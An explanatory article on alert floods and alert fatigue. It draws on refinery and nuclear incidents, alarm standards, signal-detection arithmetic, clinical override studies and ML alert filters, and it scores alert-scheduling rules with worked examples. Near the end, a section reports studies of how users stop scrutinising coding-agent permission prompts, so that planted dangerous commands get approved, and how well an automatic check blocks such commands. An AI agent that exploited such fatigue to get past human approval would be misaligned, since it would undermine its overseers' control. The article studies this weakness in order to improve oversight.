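# How AI assistants should prioritise, batch or suppress alerts when many events occur at once

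## What is an alert flood, and why do people fail in one?

An alert is a message telling a person that something may need action. Refineries, power stations, hospital wards, computer networks and vehicle fleets rely on alerts because each contains far more equipment than the people in charge could check by eye. Sensors measure pressures, heart rates or network traffic, and software compares each reading with a limit an engineer or clinician has chosen. When a reading crosses its limit, a line of text appears on a screen, usually with a sound and a flashing marker. Industry and medicine call this an alarm. The operator is the person who receives the alarm and must act on it, whatever their job title.

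An alert flood is a period in which alerts arrive faster than the operator can handle them. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021) points out that operators hardly need alarms while a plant runs steadily. They need them during an upset, which is when most alarm systems fail.

In a refinery or chemical works, the operator sits at a console, a desk with several screens. Some screens show diagrams of parts of the plant with live readings. Another shows the alarm list, with the time, name and priority of each alarm. For each alarm, the operator has to notice it, press a key to silence it, work out the cause, act on it (by closing a valve, say, or sending a colleague to look at a pump) and then wait to see whether the reading returns to normal.

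Responding to alarms depends on situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An alarm gives the operator one fact about what is happening. The operator has to work out the rest, but can follow only a few things at once. Overload occurs when more things need attention at once than a person can process.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

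On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm passed over the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire on the crude distillation unit, which splits crude oil into fractions and feeds other parts of the site, and staff shut the unit down. The storm also disturbed several other units. By the end of the morning, staff had shut down everything in the cracking complex except the fluid catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, according to a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. They kept trying to run the cracker when they should have stopped it.

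Meanwhile, liquid was collecting in a vessel whose outlet valve had closed, although the control system showed the valve as open. *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020) identifies the vessel as the debutaniser, a column that separates butane from heavier liquids. Pumps kept pushing liquid in. Once the column was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where the refinery burns off surplus gas.

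A drum ahead of the flare was meant to catch stray liquid. An automatic pump-out had once emptied it quickly, but years earlier the refinery had converted this to a slow recycling system to waste less hydrocarbon. Liquid now passed through the drum into a corroded outlet pipe designed for gas, which broke at an elbow. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped, reached a source of ignition some 110 metres away and exploded, roughly five hours after the trouble began. Nobody died, partly because few people were on site on a Sunday afternoon, but 26 were injured. The fires burned until Tuesday evening and the refinery stayed shut for nine weeks.

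Someone with a view of the whole process might have foreseen this, since liquid was entering the column and none was leaving by the proper route. The control room screens did not give that overview. One lesson Marsh draws is that displays should include the balance of material and heat going in and out.

By the regulator's count, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had 4.8 seconds per alarm, which is enough time to read a line of text and perhaps silence the alarm, but not to find out why it appeared.

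### How overload defeats an operator

An article in Chemical Engineering Progress (2017) describes several ways awareness can break down during alarm response, and the events at Milford Haven provide a plausible example of each. In attention tunnelling, a person concentrates on one problem and misses alarms about another; the staff were busy trying to restart a compressor while the column and the drum filled. Misplaced salience means the display gives an alarm the wrong prominence, and the refinery's alarms were poorly prioritised. An operator can also interpret alarms through a wrong mental model of the plant, as anyone who believed the incorrect indicated position of the debutaniser valve would have done.

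An alert flood can overwhelm even an operator who takes every alarm seriously, and may overwhelm that person sooner, because giving each alarm proper attention takes time. This kind of overload differs from alert fatigue, the decline in response that builds up over weeks and months of exposure to false or useless alerts.

The flood was one of several failures at Milford Haven. A shorter alarm list would have made it more likely that somebody noticed the vessels filling during the five hours when operators could still have stopped the cracker, though it would not have fixed the stuck valve or the thin pipe.

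The best-known earlier case is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones so that operators could concentrate on the rest. The commission also found that the panel displayed the pressure and temperature of the reactor's cooling water, but that nothing directly indicated that the two together meant the water was turning to steam. Suppressing alarms would not have fixed this. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and the commission judged that the accident would have stayed relatively insignificant if they had left it on. It blamed poor training and confusing procedures as well as the control room.

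Crews do not always fail under such conditions. *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report published in 2000, describes how six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators worked through simulated disturbances with eight different alarm designs. Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, and the alarm design affected performance only modestly. The researchers explained that the alarm systems were all generally well designed and that the crews had plenty of other information, so they could change how they gathered it when the alarms were less helpful. The operators at Milford Haven had much less information besides their alarms.

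### How many alarms make a flood

A 1998 research report for the British regulator concluded that the refinery's alarm problems were widespread in industry and that companies could prevent them, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The process industries, which make fuels, chemicals and similar products, have since agreed on a numerical definition of a flood. It starts when more than ten new alarms reach one operator within ten minutes, and it ends when a ten-minute period brings fewer than five. The lower threshold for ending prevents one long flood from being counted as several short ones each time the rate dips to eight or nine. Each Milford Haven operator, with half the load, was receiving alarms at more than twelve times the rate that starts a flood.

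Guidance also sets targets for how an alarm system should perform over weeks and months. The IChemE Safety Centre collects them as follows.

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average new alarms in ten minutes, steady running | about 1 | about 2 | more than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer (ISA and IEC) | 20 or fewer (EEMUA) | more than 20 |
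| Share of time in a flood | under 1% (ISA and IEC) | up to 2.5% | more than 2.5% |

The average of one alarm in ten minutes is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading start returning to normal. At that pace, 275 separate problems would take one person almost 46 hours. The 1% limit on floods is also strict, allowing about seven minutes in a twelve-hour shift.

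An average alarm rate can hide floods. VanCamp's *Alarm Management By the Numbers* describes a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour. That is above the target of 12 but below 18, the level at which the plant's managers would have to act, so a monthly report might raise no concern. A timeline of the same data showed long stretches with far more alarms than anyone could manage.

The abbreviations in the table refer to the three documents that engineers cite most often:

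- EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, which supports companies that own or run industrial plant. It first appeared in 1999. The fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm systems* (2024), came out in November 2024 and is the newest text of the three.
- ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation, first published in 2009. The latest edition on the American standards institute's list is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), which now carries the label "historical". Since that edition, ISA has reported that its committee is beginning work on a third revision.
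- IEC 62682, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, adapts the American standard for international use. Its second edition is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

IEC 62682 requires plants to monitor their alarm systems' performance (worded with "shall"), but it only recommends the widely used performance figures (worded with "should"). The British regulator, HSE, names IEC 62682 as relevant good practice and EEMUA 191 as a related document in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* (Hunter, Henderson and Embrey, 2015) explains that the regulator also expects sites with major hazards to show that they designed their alarm systems properly and keep them under review. A plant that exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes has therefore missed a recommendation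 and needs to explain why.

The evidence behind the figures is thin. VanCamp, who works for a maker of control systems and votes on the ISA-18.2 committee, writes that they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped draft them, and that more research on operators is needed to validate them. Some support came later. Engineers who modelled response times from video of operators in training simulators judged the limit of ten reasonable. One experiment found no effect on performance below ten alarms in ten minutes, so a follow-up, described in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, exposed working refinery operators and pipeline controllers to between 15 and 30 alarms every ten minutes for an hour. Even 30 is only about a quarter of the rate each operator faced at Milford Haven, and a test like this cannot reproduce the fear and confusion of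 a real fire.

A count also doesn't reflect what the alarms are about. Ten alarms from one failed pump may be easier to handle than four from unrelated faults in different parts of the plant. The ten-minute figures come from large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to recalibrate them. A hospital ward or a network team can use a threshold too, but it would have to find its own number. The figure of ten is best treated as a rule of thumb for recognising a flood.

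### Why one fault raises hundreds of alarms

A flood often begins with a single fault. In an example from VanCamp, a pump stops unexpectedly and the operator receives an alarm for the pump, another for low flow at its outlet and a third for low pressure. All three are accurate, but the flow and pressure alarms are consequential alerts, meaning that they are triggered by the effects of a fault that already has its own alarm. Further along the pipe, levels may fall and temperatures drift, and each of these readings has its own alarm limit. The control system may then shut down other equipment to protect it, which sets off more alarms.

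Deliberate changes also trigger alerts. When staff shut down a unit, its flows and pressures fall, and an alarm system configured for a running unit will report every fall as abnormal. These are nuisance alerts, which need no action in the present situation. Conditions at Milford Haven were highly likely to produce them, because several units were shut down while one was still running.

These problems arise because engineers configure alarms one at a time. For each reading, they ask whether a high or low value would deserve the operator's notice, and taken alone it often would. Nobody in particular is responsible for asking how many messages will arrive if sixty readings cross their limits together. Older plants often have no clear record of why a given alarm exists. Where a company has no common policy, causes and effects tend to appear on the list with similar priority, so a pump fault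 and its consequences look equally urgent.

Routine maintenance of an alarm system lowers the daily average number of alarms but does less to reduce floods. In many plants, about ten sources out of thousands produce some 80% of all alarms. Some of these are chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly as a reading hovers around its limit, and a short delay or a wider margin usually fixes them. In a flood, many of the alarms come from different sensors that are working correctly, so fixing any one alarm removes only one line from the list. Reducing floods requires logic that handles each alarm according to the other alarms and the state of the plant. Progress has been slow. Fifteen years after the first EEMUA guide, Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries*, found that flooding was still a significant problem and that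 alarm summary displays did not fully support operators during upsets.

### What an assistant can do with the alarms

An AI assistant here means any software between the sensors and the operator that determines which alerts the operator sees, when, and in what words. The simplest kind applies fixed rules, such as holding back a low-flow alarm while the pump is switched off. Others use a model of the plant, or statistics on which alarms tend to occur together. The most complex are language models, which can take in an alarm log along with manuals and shift notes and write a summary in ordinary sentences. Rule-based methods are well established, and IEC has clauses on logic-based and model-based alarming.

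Every kind of assistant depends on the same sensors as the operator. An assistant that accepted the indicated position of the debutaniser valve would have started with the same error as the people in the control room, unless it also checked that reading against the rising level in the column.

An assistant can do five things with an alarm besides passing it on. The examples show what each might have looked like at Milford Haven.

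- To *prioritise* is to rank the alarms and show the rank while still presenting all of them, for instance by putting a high liquid level in the flare drum above faults on units that staff had already shut down.
- To *merge* is to replace several related alarms with one that stands for them all, so that dozens of low flows and pressures become "crude distillation unit shut down after fire".
- To *defer* is to hold an alarm back until a later moment, as with minor equipment faults on the idle alkylation unit, which could have waited until the cracker was safe and then arrived together as a *batch*.
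- To *suppress* is to leave an alarm off the screen but keep it where the operator can call it up, which would suit low-flow alarms from pumps that staff had stopped on purpose, whereas to *filter out* those alarms would put them beyond the operator's reach.
- To *shorten* is to present an alarm in fewer words, such as "level high, outlet blocked", which is quick to read but is an *underspecified alert*, because the operator has to infer that it concerns the debutaniser.

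## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

Alert fatigue, unlike overload, continues after a flood of alarms ends. An operator with alert fatigue may ignore an alarm on a quiet shift, even with plenty of time to respond, because so many earlier alarms turned out not to matter.

Alert fatigue makes the next flood of alerts harder to handle. Serious disturbances are rare, so operators do not expect them, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report on alarm design explains that they look for other readings to confirm an alarm before they accept it. They have time to do this on a quiet shift, but when an alarm arrives every few seconds they have to fall back on habit. In a plant with many false alarms, the likely habit is to press the silence key and carry on. This is a bad habit during a serious disturbance, when most of the alarms may be true, even if many report only the effects of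 one fault.

### Two detectors in series

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an alarm and its operator as two detectors in sequence. Once the alarm sounds, the operator looks at the evidence and decides whether anything is wrong. If the operator depends on the alarm to discover a fault, the fault gets a response only if the alarm sounds and the operator then decides that something is wrong.

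A detector's sensitivity is its ability to tell a fault from ordinary variation, and its threshold is the amount of evidence needed before the alarm sounds or the operator acts. A better sensor increases the alarm's sensitivity. Moving the threshold leaves sensitivity unchanged and only trades one type of error for another. A lower threshold catches more faults but produces more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse.

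Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics behind this model, measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of faults that set off the alarm, F is the share of normal readings that set it off, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. An alarm that sounds at random has a d′ of 0. One that catches 99% of faults and sounds on 1% of normal readings has a d′ of about 4.7, which is very good.

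For the alarm and operator together, the share of faults that get a response is H × R, where R is the share of true alarms the operator acts on. A designer who looks only at the alarm may lower the threshold to raise H. That also raises F, and if the operator responds less after many false alarms, R falls and H × R can fall too, even though H has risen.

Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not get the best performance from the alarm and operator together, and that designers could gain a lot by accounting for the operator's workload. Their model also allows for the alarm and operator sharing some noisy information. For example, an operator who checks a false valve position on a second screen learns nothing new if the same faulty switch feeds both screens.

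### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose a monitoring system makes 100,000 checks, and a fault is present in 1 out of every 1,000. The alarm detects 99% of faults and sounds falsely on 1% of normal checks. It catches 99 of the 100 faults. It also raises 999 false alarms from the 99,900 normal checks. The operator therefore receives 1,098 alarms, of which 99, or about 9%, are true. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

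P(fault | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

An operator who investigates an alarm will find nothing wrong about ten times out of eleven. Catching all 100 faults would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Lowering the false alarm rate would help far more, because normal checks outnumber faults by 999 to 1.

The table compares this alarm with the same alarm at a higher threshold, where it sounds on only 0.1% of normal checks. The calculation assumes that normal and faulty readings follow bell curves of equal width. The last row assumes that the operator cannot tell true alarms from false ones and acts on about the same proportion of alarms as prove true. Psychologists call this tendency probability matching. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) suggests that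 it may help explain how clinicians respond to alerts.

| Per 100,000 checks, including 100 faults | Low threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that raise an alarm | 99 | 94 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 9% | 48% |
| Faults on which the operator acts | 9 | 46 |

Real operators have other information and would do better in both columns, so the bottom row probably exaggerates the difference. Even so, the low threshold is better overall only if the 899 extra false alarms reduce the operator's response to true alarms by less than about 5%.

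*Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, a 2026 study of children's and newborn intensive care, cites research that puts the share of intensive-care alarms that are false or clinically insignificant at 85% to 99%. False alarms and insignificant ones need different remedies. A higher threshold or a better sensor reduces false alarms, but an accurate alarm about a harmless change in heart rate is a nuisance alert, and identifying it requires knowledge of the patient.

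### Compliance and reliance

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) summarises Joachim Meyer's distinction between two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means getting on with other work while it is silent, in the belief that it will sound if something goes wrong. False alarms reduce compliance, an effect known as crying wolf. Misses reduce reliance, because an operator who knows that the alarm misses some faults has to keep checking the raw readings.

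A lower threshold tends to reduce compliance and increase reliance. The effect on the operator's other work is hard to predict, because the operator has less need to check the readings but is interrupted more often. Wickens and Colcombe tested this on student pilots, who used a joystick to hold a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while they monitored a small display for aircraft on course to come too close. The alert was right about 75% of the time. In the first experiment, it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms over 80 aircraft. In the second, with a lower threshold, it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less, but they identified conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that avoiding misses is worth some extra false alarms.

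Different base rates explain the apparent contradiction with the table above. In the experiment, 46 of the 80 aircraft were on a conflicting course, so 42 of the 58 alerts, or 72%, were true even at the low threshold. An operator has little reason to ignore alerts that are right this often. The result supports low thresholds for common hazards, but is much weaker evidence about rare ones. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems well over half the conflict alarms are false.

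Adding a middle level to the alert, a "maybe" for cases close to the limit, brought no overall benefit over the plain version, though it might have been expected to help busy pilots decide what could wait. Pilots responded faster with the middle level when the joystick task was easy and more slowly when the task was hard.

An assistant that suppresses alarms in effect raises the alarm threshold, so the operator should comply more readily with the alarms that remain. But if the operator discovers that the assistant has hidden a true alarm, they may rely on it much less and spend the time saved on reading alarms checking for missing ones. By contrast, Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that some people may keep depending on an alert that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it.

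### What clinicians do with repeated alerts

Medical software logs each alert and what the clinician did with it, so clinics have some of the most detailed records of how people respond. Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The software gave them reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and warnings about drug interactions and allergies. In a year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and accepted about 19% of them, and received about 1,000 drug warnings and accepted fewer than 1%.

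Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and nearly a third of the drug warnings. Clinicians who had overridden a drug warning once went on to override 99.9% of its repeats. The number of patients they saw made no measurable difference.

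These results suggest that people fail to respond to alerts more because they are short of attention at that moment than because they have gradually become desensitised. To look for gradual desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked six newly introduced reminders month by month. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, which clinicians had good reason to decline later in the season if patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. The test was weak, though. The six reminders joined dozens of others in a system the network had used since 2003, so fatigue may already have reduced the response before they appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

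It is also unclear whether more frequent or repeated reminders caused clinicians to accept fewer of them. The study compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders per visit may have had patients with more pressing problems, which a count of illnesses would only partly capture. A declined reminder may also come back at the next visit, so low acceptance could cause repeats as well as result from them.

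Timing and relevance also affect whether people respond. In the 2026 qualitative study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Most of the reminders that Ancker and colleagues studied appeared at that moment. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerting from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4. In some of the studies, staff had deliberately disabled alarms.

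Other researchers have surveyed nurses to look for a link between alarm fatigue and patient safety. Gülşen and Arslan (2025), in *The Effect of Alarm Fatigue on the Tendency to Make Medical Errors*, surveyed 201 nurses from surgical intensive care units at six public hospitals in Adana, Turkey. Nurses with more alarm fatigue also reported a greater tendency to make errors, and fatigue accounted for 14.5% of the variation in that tendency. (The correlation was −0.381, negative because a low score on the error scale means more errors.) Sarioğlu and Amarat (2025), in *The Relationship Between Alarm Fatigue and Medical Error Tendency*, surveyed 250 intensive-care nurses in Ordu province and found a much weaker correlation of 0.168, or less than 3% of the variation. Both surveys relied on nurses' self-reports at a single point in time, and neither counted actual errors. A nurse worn out by long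 shifts could score badly on both scales even if alarms had not caused the errors.

### Is an override a mistake?

Researchers often measure alert fatigue by the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a critical review from 2026, warns against assuming that an override means fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. The alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason to make an exception. In the base-rate example, an operator with perfect judgement would dismiss 91% of the alarms.

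*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Where pharmacists or doctors checked the overrides against guidelines and patient records, they judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate. Allergy alerts came out as the least useful, with 63.4% to 100% of overrides judged appropriate, compared with 27% to 87.5% for alerts about patients with weak kidneys. All five studies that looked at harm linked inappropriate overrides with more adverse drug events. If a hospital has a 90% override rate, its clinicians could therefore be sensibly dismissing poor alerts or missing dangerous prescriptions, and it would have to review a sample of overrides to find out which.

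To show that excess alerts cause people to miss useful ones, researchers need to change the alerts and measure what happens, and few have done this well. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) assessed 69 studies and found that most fell short of its quality criteria. Only 2 of the 13 randomised trials concealed the allocation to groups, and only 12 of the 56 before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes.

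Before-and-after figures can also mislead because retiring alerts that everyone overrides lowers the override rate, even if people respond to the remaining alerts just as before. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug alerts. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month made no significant difference to prescribing. Those alerts probably had little effect even before they were removed, since 55% of the physicians surveyed admitted to dismissing alerts unread.

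A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units provides better evidence. The units switched, in random order, to a system that warned doctors only about high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, the rate at which staff gave those combinations fell by 12% after adjustment for other factors. But only five of the units had used drug-interaction alerts before, so some of the improvement may have come from gaining relevant alerts rather than losing irrelevant ones.

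### Machine-learning filters for clinical alerts

Several recent projects have used machine learning to cut the number of clinical alerts. The reductions are large, but there is much less evidence about what happened to patients.

*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, a 2026 study at several hospitals, followed 445 patients with implanted heart monitors, nearly all fitted to investigate fainting. Clinicians reviewed 4,261 alerts before the AI filter came into use and 2,509 afterwards, a fall of 41.1%. The filter suppressed 1,007 alerts in the later period, so clinicians would have had 3,516 to review without it. The filter itself therefore cut alerts by 28.6%, and the rest of the fall, 745 alerts, had some other cause. The number of suppressed alerts also doesn't show whether any of them recorded a dangerous heart rhythm.

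Other systems generate new alerts instead of filtering existing ones. MedGuard uses machine learning to look for prescriptions that do not match the patient's recorded diagnoses. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that MedGuard raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions and that clinicians accepted 56.55% of its recommendations, well above the usual rate for rule-based systems. But the study had no control group, and clinicians sometimes accepted an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record without changing the drug.

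Sheba Medical Center in Israel compared its old rule-based alerts with those from MedAware, another machine-learning system. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts, which were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. With so few alerts, the last figure is probably the rate of changes per alert. If so, the total number of changes fell by roughly nine-tenths. Whether that is good depends on how many of the lost changes would have protected a patient, which can't be determined from these figures.

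*Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (2026) reports that a simpler filter, based on clinical limits and how long a reading stayed beyond them, cut the median number of alerts per patient per day from 74 to 5. The paper states that the study cannot establish whether signs of real deterioration still got through the filter.

Hiding alerts can do harm. Many hospitals mute models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for a while after each alert to spare their staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) simulated this and found that the model's AUC dropped to 0.53. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC probably dropped because patients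 who later developed sepsis often set off an early false alert, which then muted the alerts that would have come at the critical time.

Developers have also built filters that learn from how each prescriber responds to alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that such filters have proved feasible only in single-site studies. But if a tired doctor dismisses good alerts along with bad ones, a filter trained on those dismissals will suppress good alerts too.

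### Permission prompts from coding agents

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, are a new source of alerts because they may ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls it "approval fatigue" when users click through so many of these prompts that they stop paying close attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently do not approve everything out of habit. Many also try to avoid the prompts, starting a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips them. Like a clinical override rate, the 97% figure does not show whether people were paying attention. If almost all the commands were safe, users were right to approve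 almost all of them.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like fatigue setting in within a single session, much faster than the weeks or months that the clinical studies describe.

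The testers knew they were taking part in a study and were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. If the dangerous prompt did not appear at a random point, the later group may have contained more people who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

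That check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its success rate did not decline as sessions went on. Anthropic does not say what share of harmless commands it blocked by mistake. Dangerous commands are presumably rare in ordinary work, so that share would largely determine whether users could trust a block.

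## Which alert should come first, and which can wait?

Even if every alert is true and the operator trusts them all, the operator can deal with only one at a time. Designers set part of the order in advance by giving each alert a priority. An assistant can adjust that order as events unfold, or hold an alert back until the operator is free.

### Severity and time to act

Process plants usually set an alarm's priority by how severe the consequence would be if nobody responded and how much time is left to prevent it. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) lists four methods from EEMUA 191. In a priority matrix, engineers score the hazard and the time until the consequence, then multiply the two scores. They can also convert safety, environmental and financial losses into common units and add them up,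 rank each alarm by the worst of those three consequences, or follow a flowchart that covers time, safety, environment and cost in turn.

These methods can disagree. Suppose a pump alarm warns of a minor injury, a small spill and a large repair bill, while a gas alarm warns only of a serious injury. Adding up the losses might put the pump alarm first, but ranking by the worst consequence would probably put the gas alarm first. A company should decide how much money or pollution counts for as much as an injury before a flood of alarms starts, because an assistant cannot rank the two alarms otherwise.

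Priorities help only if few alarms are rated high. The Energy Institute and the IChemE Safety Centre both set a target of about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high priority, and the Energy Institute adds a target of about 20 critical alarms in the whole system. In a flood of 100 alarms with that mix, five would be high priority, and an operator who spent three minutes on each could handle them in 15 minutes. If 60 of the 100 were high priority, they would take three hours, and the operator couldn't use the rating to choose among them.

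A plant could easily end up with too many high-priority alarms. An engineer who reviews one alarm at a time has a reason to choose "high" when in doubt, since nobody is likely to blame them for being too cautious. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, a surplus of high-priority alarms means either that the plant is grossly unsafe or that the priorities are wrong. It recommends reviewing the full list, because changing priorities one alarm at a time can do harm. It also suggests tracking the priorities of the alarms that actually sound as well as those in the database. The two can differ in an alarm flood, when one serious fault may set off many severe alarms at once.

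The Energy Institute also repeats EEMUA 191's principle that priority should help operators decide which alarms to deal with first, never which to ignore. That works on a busy shift, but the same guidance warns that an operator who gets more than 100 alarms in ten minutes will probably abandon the alarm system altogether, and so ignore most alarms whatever the designers intended.

### Warning, caution and advisory

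Aircraft designers follow a simpler scheme, with three levels based on urgency. *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) gives the text of the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's rule on alerts for the crews of large aircraft, in force since January 2011.

| Level | When the crew must know | When the crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
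| Advisory | No set time | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, and designers must rank the alerts within each of these levels where necessary. The definitions of these levels do not treat severity as a separate criterion, so a serious problem that leaves the crew an hour to respond could rank below a less serious one that needs action now.

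The FAA's guidance, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), adds a top group for time-critical warnings, such as those for windshear or for flying too close to the ground. Each has its own voice message or tone, so that pilots know what is wrong without looking at another display. Audible alerts should normally play one at a time, each finishing before the next begins. A more urgent alert must interrupt if waiting would delay the crew's response. The interrupted alert may then play again if its cause is still present. Speaking alerts in turn is slow, which is one reason to plan their wording around what the crew already knows.

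An alert's priority can also change during a flight. Near high ground, for example, the most urgent spoken terrain warnings go ahead of other warnings. Similarly, a refinery could give a rising drum level a higher priority once the drum's outlet has closed, because the operator then has less time. The FAA expects manufacturers to document analyses and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts do not harm safety. It would be reasonable to expect the same from the makers of an assistant that changes alert priorities in a control room.

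### Choosing what to give up

Suppose three alerts arrive together and each takes the operator three minutes to handle. Harm is measured in arbitrary units, and the operator prevents it only by finishing the work in time.

- Alert A costs 100 if the operator has not finished by minute 10.
- Alert B costs 60 if the operator has not finished by minute 4.
- Alert C costs 10 if the operator has not finished by minute 7.

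An operator who takes the most severe alert first works in the order A, B, C. The operator finishes A at minute 3, but finishes B at minute 6 and C at minute 9, both too late, so the loss is 70. An operator who works in deadline order (B, C, A) finishes the alerts at minutes 3, 6 and 9 and loses nothing.

If any order gets everything done in time, deadline order does too. Suppose a plan meets every deadline but puts A just before B, even though B is due first. Swapping them makes B finish sooner, so it is still in time. A now finishes when B used to, which was before B's deadline and therefore before A's later one. Repeating such swaps turns any successful plan into deadline order without making anything late.

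The property does not help when the operator cannot finish every alert on time. If a fourth alert, D, causes a loss of 30 unless the operator finishes it by minute 8, the deadline order becomes B, C, D, A. The operator then finishes D at minute 9 and A at minute 12, both too late, and loses 130, including the largest loss from any single alert. If the operator drops C and handles B, D and A in that order, all three are finished on time and the loss is only 10.

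No plan can do better, because the four alerts need 12 minutes of work and the last deadline is at minute 10. The operator must miss at least one, and missing C does the least harm. The table also includes a rule, similar to a priority matrix, that ranks each alert by the harm from missing it divided by the minutes left.

| Rule | Loss with A, B and C | Loss with A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe first | 70 | 100 |
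| Earliest deadline first | 0 | 130 |
| Highest cost per minute left first | 10 | 40 |
| Choose what to drop, then earliest deadline first | 0 | 10 |

The combined score avoids the worst results, but it still wastes time on alerts that the operator can no longer resolve in time. In a flood, the assistant therefore has to choose which alerts to drop as well as which to put first. It can try every possible set of alerts to keep, check whether the operator could finish each set in deadline order, and pick the workable set that leaves the least harm from dropped alerts. Four alerts give 16 sets and twenty give about a million, which a computer can still manage, and there are faster methods for longer lists.

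The assistant can give up C without hiding it. It could pass C to a colleague, who would have time to handle it, or leave it on the screen with a note that nobody is working on it.

The example is simpler than a real flood of alerts. It assumes that the assistant knows every cost, deadline and handling time, that no more alerts arrive, and that the alerts have separate causes. In a real plant, closing one valve may clear five alerts, and a neglected minor fault may grow into a major one. The assistant would need to revise its plan often.

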